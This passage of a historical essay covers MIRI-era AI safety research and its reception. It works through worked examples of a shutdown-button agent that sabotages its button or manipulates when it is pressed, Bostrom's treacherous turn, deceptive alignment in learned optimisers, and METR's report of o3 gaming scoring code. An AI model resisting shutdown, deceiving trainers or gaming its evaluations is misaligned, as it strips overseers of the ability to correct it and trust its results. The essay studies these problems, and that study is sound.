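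To make the problem small enough to study, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its ordinary goal is a utility function U_N, which the programmers wrote but do not fully trust. Another function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one utility function U that makes the agent

1. shut down if someone presses the button,
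2. not prevent anyone from pressing it,
3. not press it or cause anyone else to press it,
4. build only successors that also obey the button, and
5. otherwise pursue U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on, and the chance of a press is one half. If shutting down earns 0, the agent expects 5 points. Sabotaging the button takes effort worth 1 point but guarantees a net 9, so the agent does it. If shutting down earns 20, the agent expects 15, and it could get more by frightening its programmers into pressing the button. It leaves the button alone only if the two outcomes are worth about the same, and that balance would not last. For example, an agent that won the lottery would have more to lose from a shutdown.

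Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way to keep the balance. He imagined an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator. Such an AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it does not care whether the explosives go off. In the version that Soares and colleagues tested, the agent receives a payment *f* that makes up the difference:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

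U = U_S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does,

where *f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*].

Here *a* is the agent's first action and E is an expected value. If carrying on is worth 10 and an orderly shutdown is worth 2, the formula adds 8 to the value of shutdown, so the agent expects 10 either way. If sabotaging the button lowers the value of carrying on to 9, the added amount changes so that shutdown is also worth 9. Sabotage would leave the agent a point worse off in both cases, so it leaves the button alone.

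However, the compensation *f* also covers damage the agent does to its own ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little time, which lowers its score by 0.01 points. If the agent does this, it expects 9.99 points whether or not the button is pressed. If it doesn't, a shutdown would leave the machines running and U_S would fall to, say, −1,000. But *f* would then rise to 1,010, so the agent would expect 10 points either way. It therefore leaves the machines uncontrollable to gain 0.01 points, and it would do so however bad the consequences were.

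The agent also has a reason to manage the news, which here means arranging for its button to be pressed after bad luck. In a second example, a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The payment raises the value of tails to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button.

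| Requirement | Result under utility indifference |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Met |
| Do not prevent a press | Fails: the agent removes anything that would press the button after good news |
| Do not cause a press | Fails: the agent arranges a press after bad news |
| Build only successors that obey | Fails: the agent will not accept even a tiny cost for this |
| Otherwise pursue the ordinary goal | Met only in an odd sense, because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button |

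Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with successors, but it still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. It is also hard to define a safe shutdown. A machine that stops while lifting a steel beam may kill someone, but if it must first take down everything it has built, it may need to stay on for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open" and might require giving up utility maximisation altogether. Elliott Thornley, who had criticised the coherence theorems, has since tried giving up one part of it, completeness. His agent has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so it has no reason to use resources to change the date.

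This seems to be MIRI's most useful result, although it is negative. A reasonable engineer might have proposed the compensating reward, and anyone can check with simple arithmetic that it fails.

### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem could also help programs cooperate. Suppose two programs play the game from MIRI's agenda, in which two cooperators get 2 points each but a lone defector gets 3. They play once, and each can read the other's code first. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against a copy with one extra space in its code.

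In 2014 Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky studied a program they called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, this rule seems circular, because each program's choice depends on the other's. Let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of *P*, each program will find it and cooperate, so *P* is true. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional, written □*P* → *P*, so by Löb's theorem it also proves *P*. Both programs therefore cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

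FairBot also defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof of cooperation. However, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points instead of a possible 3. Another program, PrudentBot, gets the 3 points by defecting in that case, but still cooperates with FairBot. These programs can search through proofs for ever, which no real program can do. In 2016, Andrew Critch showed that a similar result holds for limited searches if the limit is large enough.

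### Agents that others can predict

The same interest in copies and predictions led to new work on decision theory. In a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb, a reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. *Causal* decision theory still recommends taking both, because the money is already in place. *Evidential* decision theory recommends taking one, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. But it can also lead an agent to choose an action because it would be evidence of a good outcome, even if it does nothing to cause that outcome, as the agent with the little arm did.

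Yudkowsky answered that an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The predictor has in effect run the same procedure, so the agent takes one box. Wei Dai's *updateless* decision theory goes further and has the agent follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000, but only to people who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of (10,000 − 100) ÷ 2, or $4,950. An ordinary agent that sees tails has no reason to pay, so before the toss it would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it already follows the policy of paying.

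Nobody could give a good account of "what would happen if I chose differently". An agent might choose between a $5 note and a $10 note by looking for proofs about the result of each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $10 would earn nothing, it takes the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true in ordinary logic, because the agent never takes the $10. By Löb's theorem, a proof of this statement can exist, and a badly designed agent may act on it.

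### A market in theorems

MIRI was proudest of a result on logical uncertainty. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor published a method called *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. They treated the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can run reasonably fast. The prices are good if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

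Suppose the market has to price a long series of claims that some distant digit of π is a 7, long before it has time to calculate the digits. About one such claim in ten is true. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share in every claim and make 10 cents on average, and its profits would keep growing. To prevent this, the price must settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits better. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that the absence of such a trader is enough to make the market learn many kinds of pattern and form sensible beliefs about its own future prices. They also gave an algorithm that meets this condition, but it is far too slow to use, and the guarantees hold only eventually, with no limit on how long that takes.

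### What outsiders made of it

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky was running, assessed the value of this research. MIRI chose five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason about itself. Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah advised on the review, and seven professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy (2016) reported that most of the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

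The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which used a strong extra axiom to make a proof-checking program accept "if this is provable, it is true". The sample was also a little unfair to MIRI. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured newer staff, and it left out earlier work with Christiano, partly to avoid a conflict of interest. Logical induction was still confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it, and the review did not cover corrigibility. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been true, but it also meant that a bad review would be little evidence against the work.

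Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. The next year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, after a leading machine-learning researcher had praised logical induction.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had spent more than a hundred hours on the question. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, but he found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also thought that good basic science would have won over more AI researchers. He put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe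 AI at about 20 per cent if there were little other safety research, and about 10 per cent once he allowed for the alternatives. His preferred alternative was training AI to reason in ways that people approve of. He still wanted MIRI to continue at its current size, because hardly anyone else would do this work.

Dewey made an exception for decision theory. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance there, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He recognised that this weakened his argument against MIRI's other work, which relied on the lack of support among AI researchers. He answered that philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely thought well of it, whereas most AI researchers who had looked closely at the other work did not.

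### Becoming less confused

Soares replied that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the real world will face it, and because people who understand such reasoning can spot and fix many kinds of failure. MIRI did not expect to prove an AI free of bugs, or to match each theorem to a particular disaster. He compared the mistakes he feared to a seemingly minor decision in the early 1970s, about how the programming language C should mark the end of a piece of text, that was still causing security holes decades later.

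In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished this defence from the more ambitious hope that a precise theory would let people build an agent they fully understood. By then, MIRI had named the more modest aim of clearer thinking *deconfusion*. The aim is reasonable, and the work on the shutdown button partly achieved it. But progress towards it is hard to measure, so a programme with no other aim can continue for a long time without anyone being able to say that it has failed.

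In 2017 MIRI began research that was separate from agent foundations but also aimed at deconfusion. In December 2020 it said that this research, most of it unpublished, had gone too slowly and that it would look for other approaches. In 2024 MIRI stopped supporting its agent foundations team, whose members went on working independently.

In August 2026, readers of *What just happened?*, a retrospective on LessWrong, were still arguing about whether intelligence is too messy for a theory like Newton's. One reader answered that only a few people had ever seriously tried to find such a theory. Another pointed out that steam engines came a century before thermodynamics, and a third replied that James Watt's engine had depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. A contributor whom the paper on FairBot credits with its main result saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems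 that companies were building, and called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

Work on tiling has moved away from agents that reason by proof. Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their design. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched conditions under which they would, if they maximise expected utility and follow versions of updateless decision theory. One condition is, roughly, that the agent can tell exactly which action its future self will judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of notes that builds on that paper's proof, allows the agent to be slightly wrong about this. The error carries through to the result without growing, but the agent can be sure it has no reason to change its design only if the error shrinks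 to zero as it learns.

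## How did these ideas reach academia, funders and AI companies?

A few people with academic posts or money spread these ideas, usually in a milder form. Yudkowsky never went to university, and the institute published most of its early work on its own website. But by the end of 2015, leading AI researchers had called for research on making advanced AI safe, Elon Musk had funded some of it, and a new company, OpenAI, had set out to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

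### Into print

Bostrom was the most important of these people. He founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. In December 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the third edition of their standard AI textbook. According to Timelines, it was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. In a short passage, Russell and Norvig reported his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start but expect their own designs to have flaws.

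In 2010 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published David Chalmers's long paper on the singularity. He remarked that people had discussed the subject mostly outside universities, including at workshops the Singularity Institute organised. He set out the case as numbered premises, so that critics could say which one they rejected. He also considered safeguards, such as developing the AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. More than twenty commentators replied in the journal, including Robin Hanson, who argued that conflict between people and their machines would resemble older conflicts between generations.

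Springer's *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Timelines dates to April 2013, contained several chapters by the institute's researchers, including Muehlhauser and Helm's essay about the Golem Genie. The editors printed critical replies after some chapters. In a reply to Yudkowsky, a philosopher compared his advice on Friendly AI to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is correct but unhelpful. He complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing newer than 2004 and went straight to superhuman AI without explaining how it would be developed. He argued that the route matters because AI that grew out of self-driving cars might fail in different ways from AI that grew out of military robots. This was a fair criticism of an argument that aimed to cover every possible design. Academic publication had made the argument easier to cite but had not persuaded many people.

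### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more people. Much of its content came from the institute and its circle: the seed AI, the AI that talks its way out of a box, the difficulty of stating human values, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition as a possible answer. Bostrom combined these with his own two theses from 2012.

He also added the question of when a leading project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to let it take over the world. He coined the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending. He sorted safeguards into those that limit what an AI can do, such as confinement, and those that shape its goals. He seriously considered futures that interested Yudkowsky less, including brain emulation and a world with many competing superintelligences.

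The book contained little new evidence, but it put in one place a case that readers had previously had to piece together from hundreds of blog posts. Bostrom was also an Oxford professor who admitted his doubts, warning in the preface that many of the book's points were "probably wrong". In August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

### Puerto Rico

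Five months later Musk attended a conference in San Juan with many of the people he had been reading about. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, had invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people worried about superintelligence for a long weekend without journalists. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell, Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind among the organisers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to pay for the conference. He had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a similar centre at Cambridge, and had matched donations to the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2010–11, when Thiel was still its best-known backer.

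On the Sunday afternoon, Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Yudkowsky, Vinge and DeepMind's Shane Legg joined the panel. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI that December, also attended the conference.

The open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) followed. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from CSER in Cambridge. The signatories eventually included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Yudkowsky and several of Yudkowsky's colleagues.

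The letter was easy to sign. It says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and that research towards this is timely, but it never mentions superintelligence or extinction. An accompanying paper with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), discusses both after several pages on jobs, self-driving cars and weapons. It cites MIRI's work on self-modifying systems and on shutdown, and argues that the chance of human-level AI need not be high to justify some research, just as the chance of a fire need not be high to justify insuring a house.

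Russell and colleagues also quoted a panel that the field's main professional society had convened in 2008–09. Its members had expressed "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted research on preventing unexpected behaviour. Selman and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the panel, both helped to organise the conference. The signatures are therefore good evidence that safety had become a respectable research topic, but not that the signatories accepted MIRI's picture. One signatory, LeCun, later became a prominent critic of it.

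### Musk's money and Open Philanthropy's

On 15 January CSER announced that Musk was giving $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The letter gave him a reason he could state publicly, though he had been warning about AI since the previous summer.

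Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 37 of them won grants worth about $7 million in total. One grant went to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI. Three went to projects on learning people's preferences from their behaviour, and others went to work on the economy, weapons and a new Oxford–Cambridge policy centre. Most of the winners had no connection with MIRI. For the first time, academics could win a grant specifically for AI safety without joining the small group that had started the field.

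Musk's gift covered only $6 million of this round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that strong proposals would not fail for lack of money. Its staff admitted in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. They suspected that small budgets and a demanding application process had put off some leading laboratories.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close ties among the people involved. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew. Nate Soares, his successor at MIRI, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and MIRI had submitted two proposals. A review panel chose the winners, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing these ties, but the field's main new funder and its oldest research group already belonged to the same social circle.

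That circle was *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. AI risk was an obvious candidate for its attention because the problem was neglected and might kill everyone. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015, less than three years after Karnofsky declined to recommend MIRI to donors. He now took the danger seriously. Although Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's mathematics unfavourably, it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022.

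### A cleaning robot

Dario Amodei had followed the argument from early on. In 2011 he was on the phone call that began a long exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the institute. He met its leaders with Karnofsky in 2013 and helped Open Philanthropy assess the grant applications in 2015. In June 2016 he and five co-authors, among them Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about *accidents*, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design, and argued that people could usefully discuss these without bringing in superintelligence.

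Their running example was an office cleaning robot that learns from rewards. Each of their five problems resembles something that people had been saying about superintelligence for years:

| Problem | What the robot might do | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because going round it takes longer | The outcome pump ignores whatever the wish leaves out |
| Reward hacking | Cover its camera so that it sees no mess | An AI wires people's faces into permanent smiles |
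| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable because its owner cannot check every item | People cannot check a machine's cure for cancer |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Some mistakes cannot be undone |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office in a factory, where they are dangerous | A superintelligence has options that no test included |

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the earlier paper as turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. That is broadly right, but safe exploration and distributional shift were already established topics in machine learning. This overlap with existing research was part of the earlier paper's appeal. A graduate student could quickly test an idea about reward hacking on a simulated robot, and a supervisor who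 thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense could still approve the project.

But the cleaning robot example made the problem look more ordinary than MIRI believed it was, because few people would expect such a robot to resist being switched off.

### Ancestry

The best-known attack on the movement comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (here meaning the LessWrong community), effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the goal of building general AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and argue that eugenicists' prejudices are still widespread among the people pursuing it.

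Some of this ancestry is well documented. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued about superintelligence on the Extropians list. Torres notes in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also cites a racist email about intelligence that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s. Bostrom apologised for it in 2023, but Torres considers the apology inadequate.

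Some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms do not depend on ancestry. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, explains their argument that a system meant to do everything cannot be made safe because nobody can design adequate tests for it. Similar doubts about testing had led Yudkowsky to look for proofs, whereas Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build systems with limited, well-defined uses. They also argue that talk of future catastrophe lets companies present themselves as humanity's protectors while avoiding blame for the harm their products already cause, and a company could do this even if the future danger were real.

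The origins of these ideas are a poor guide to whether the danger is real. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, judging an idea by its origins, and points out that having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather does not make someone a eugenicist. Brennan is more sympathetic in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, saying that the TESCREAL label helps outsiders notice assumptions shared by quarrelling factions in Silicon Valley, such as that human minds are not special and that the future will soon become very strange. But plenty of people accept one of the ideas it groups together and reject others. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years has reason to worry without any theory about the far future.

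Brennan is right about this. Whether Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is sound doesn't depend on what its readers think of transhumanism. Where an idea came from matters more when the evidence for it is people's judgement. A hundred independent estimates that AI is dangerous are much stronger evidence than the same estimates from a hundred people who learned to think about AI from the same essays.

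### A closed circle?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that four activities sustain the AI safety community and reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, get career advice from the same community, take a job at an AI company, and continue to read safety papers on the community's forums. They also say the ideas spread so quickly partly because of the money that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt.

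Most academic fields also train their own recruits and award their own prizes, so this pattern does not show that AI safety's conclusions are wrong. Unlike those fields, though, much of AI safety grew up outside universities, with fewer outsiders in a position to object. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's burdens but may also have lost some of its strengths.

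AI safety researchers mostly write papers with each other, and so do AI ethics researchers, who work mainly on unfairness, accountability and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Only 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the camps.

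Safety and ethics specialists do mostly collaborate within their own field, but the headline figure of 83 per cent seems to leave out everyone who had published on both subjects, who made up 51 per cent of the authors analysed. The figure can be reproduced from the specialists alone. Of collaborations involving safety specialists, 73.5 per cent were with other safety specialists, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. For every collaboration between the two groups, that makes about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9 collaborations, or 83 per cent, were within a group. The study's definition of safety is also broad enough to include much ordinary work on robustness, so MIRI may have had little influence on many of the researchers it counts under safety.

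According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers complain that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, while safety researchers complain that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Both complaints can be true, but they aren't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Did the warnings help to start the companies?

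Gebru and Torres also make the historical claim that these ideologies drive the race to build general AI, and origins are the right kind of evidence for that claim. People who fear AI often say something similar, with more regret. For example, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that "doomer" writings, which predict catastrophe, inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

The institute influenced DeepMind mostly through introductions. Legg had read Yudkowsky's work and argued with him for years before founding the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel through that year's Singularity Summit, and Thiel became an important early investor. Truthdig notes that Tallinn did too. Legg already wanted to build general AI and had objected to Yudkowsky's decision to stop, but the institute's circle helped him find the money when few investors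 took the idea seriously.

The case for influence is stronger at OpenAI, because fear of AI was part of the reason for starting it. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he praised Bostrom's book. He thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for reading drafts. In May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI in December. In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing an opponent, but the letters and blog posts from 2015 support the claim.

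Anthropic has the closest ties. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, giving safety as a main reason, and Tallinn led its first large investment round.

There might still have been a race without the warnings. AlexNet showed what neural networks could do in 2012, and Google and Facebook were already hiring the best researchers by the time *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Google staff invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Large companies had plenty of commercial reasons to continue. Truthdig's account accepts that profit was a motive but treats the ideology as equally essential, which this record cannot establish. The warnings probably had more effect on who built advanced AI, and how soon, than on whether anyone did.

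Altman's reasoning in 2015 was close to Vinge's 1993 point about competition. The institute had hoped its readers would instead conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe. Yudkowsky later said that the launch of OpenAI had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival by turning a field with one clear leader into a contest. The companies also pay for a large share of AI safety research, but nobody can test whether that makes up for the extra competition.

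## How well did the picture fit deep learning?

The companies that these warnings helped inspire built AI from large neural networks, which the institute's writers had not expected. Engineers choose a network's overall design and its training data, and a program then adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, a little at a time until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows, and researchers can so far read only fragments of them from the weights. How much this damages the early picture depends on which parts of it relied on people designing the machine.

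### What the founders expected

In *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (1998), Yudkowsky described two rival camps and joined neither. Classical AI treated thought as manipulating symbols by high-level rules, while connectionism held that nobody could program intelligence explicitly. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described a mind as a system of specialised, interdependent parts on five levels, from code and the senses up to deliberation. Anyone building a mind to this plan would have to understand each part.

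Yudkowsky also thought of the goal as a separate part of an AI. In 2006 Hibbard pointed out that Yudkowsky separated an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, as reinforcement learning does. Yudkowsky's paperclip agent is built this way, so a programmer could swap its goal for another.

In the early picture, progress in AI would come from insight. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, a paper from the institute, lists what would follow if intelligence were easy to understand. Human-level AI might arrive with little warning and then improve suddenly, but people might also be able to design AI transparent enough to be demonstrably safe. The same assumption therefore supported both the institute's fear of sudden improvement and its hope for transparent design. Deep learning has so far given developers rapid progress without much understanding, so it weakens the hope more than the fear.

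Yudkowsky was scornful of neural networks. In *Failure By Analogy* (2008), he wrote that the usual kind resembles biology "around as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim". He argued that a network's likeness to the brain was no reason to expect it to think. An aeroplane flies because its wings push air downwards, and it would fly just as well if no bird had ever existed. He suggested that brains might owe their abilities to a design that natural selection had refined over a long time, and that neurons might simply be the material evolution had available. In a later chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, he accused early believers in intelligent neural networks of "wishful thinking".

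His argument about analogy was sound, but it left open whether the networks would work for some other reason. In December 2008 he went further in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, arguing that people who want to make real progress must truly understand what they are trying to make. When LessWrong reposted the essay, a reader correctly replied that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives.

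Yudkowsky has since conceded part of this. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to general AI. He added that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had thought the approach could, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

### Did MIRI bet against deep learning?

Critics on LessWrong say that MIRI bet heavily against neural networks and lost. They cite Yudkowsky's mockery of the approach and point out that MIRI hired people trained in mathematics and philosophy while largely ignoring neuroscience and early deep learning.

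MIRI's defenders answer that Yudkowsky objected to neural networks mainly because they were unsafe, and there is good evidence for this from the time. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he wrote that "neural networks are opaque" and that their inventors had not been thinking about Friendly AI. He feared that people would end up with powerful, mature techniques that could not produce a Friendly AI unless somebody redid decades of work. He also admired a running robot controlled by a network of about twenty artificial neurons, because its builders knew what each neuron did.

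Yudkowsky also thought in 2008 that old-fashioned symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon", according to a commenter who quoted him on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. He has said that MIRI used logic in its research because it let people study one confusing problem at a time, and that MIRI never assumed real AI would be logical.

Some defenders suggest that if he had privately expected neural networks to succeed, he would have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous method. Nobody can check this, and it doesn't explain why he discussed them so often. A simpler explanation is that he shared the common doubts about neural networks at a time when the best ones were known for reading handwritten digits.

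In the same discussion of the fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, said that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". He compared forecasting AI to watching Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. An observer can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. He said Yudkowsky had always thought that even a machine whose makers understood every part would be very hard to make safe, so an opaque one could only be harder.

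This is a reasonable defence of the conclusion that AI is dangerous, but a weaker one of the research programme. MIRI had to guess which problems would matter, and that depended partly on how people would build AI. A MIRI researcher accepted on LessWrong that Yudkowsky had failed to foresee the success of neural networks, and described MIRI's work as a bet on safer approaches that it expected would probably fail. But MIRI also misjudged how soon neural networks, which it considered less safe, would work, and safer approaches are of little use if they arrive too late.

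### Where a trained system gets its goals

Developers still choose what to reward, but the training program uses the reward as a score for changing the weights. The finished system does not have to contain any description of the reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It was still good at jumping over obstacles, but nothing in its training had distinguished getting the coin from going right.

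Evan Hubinger and colleagues had given the best-known theory of such failures in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). One of them was Scott Garrabrant, who had led MIRI's work on logical induction. They considered the case in which training produces a network that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. They called this network a *mesa-optimiser*, and distinguished two problems:

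- **Outer alignment:** does the training score reward what the developers want?
- **Inner alignment:** does the network pursue what the score rewards, or something that merely went along with it during training?

Their main example of the second problem is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

The worst case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network behaves well because it expects training to change its goals otherwise. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the network must have goals that concern what happens after future changes to its weights, understand that training is selecting for certain behaviour, and expect the threat of modification to end. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but the wrong goal can arise in training without anyone writing it in.

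The theory keeps the old assumption that a powerful system will be an optimising agent, but places the agent inside the network. A network might instead contain a large collection of habits, some of them conflicting, with no overall objective. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could favour a learned optimiser because a general search procedure can handle many situations, but they had no clear example of such an optimiser in a large network.

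### What reward does

Alex Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, challenged another old assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Writers on AI risk often supposed that an agent trained by reward would want reward, and would therefore seize control of whatever supplied it. Turner replied that reward mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it. In one of the simplest methods, the update after an action *a* is

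change in weights = *α* × *R* × ∇ log π(*a*).

Here π(*a*) is the probability the system gave to the action, and ∇ log π(*a*) is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. The reward *R* and the constant *α* scale the step.

Suppose a cleaning robot is equally likely to tidy a room or to cover its camera so that it sees no mess. The robot has one weight for each action, and *α* is 1. If it tidies and receives a reward of 1, its probability of tidying rises from 50 to 73 per cent. This change does not require the robot to know that reward exists. If it never covers the camera during training, no reward can directly strengthen that tendency, however much reward it would have earned by doing so.

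Turner left open the possibility that a system could come to seek reward, but his argument shows that this needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that the system tries cheating during training and finds that it works. Programming tasks offer many opportunities to cheat. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, but in under 1 per cent on another set. When asked to make a program faster, o3 once found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned that. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour was what the user had intended, it answered no ten times out of ten.

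These results fit Turner's account of how training shapes habits, but they are less reassuring than his title might suggest. A model that has learned to look for whatever determines its score behaves much like one whose goal is a high score, at least on tasks like those it was trained on.

### Counting possible goals

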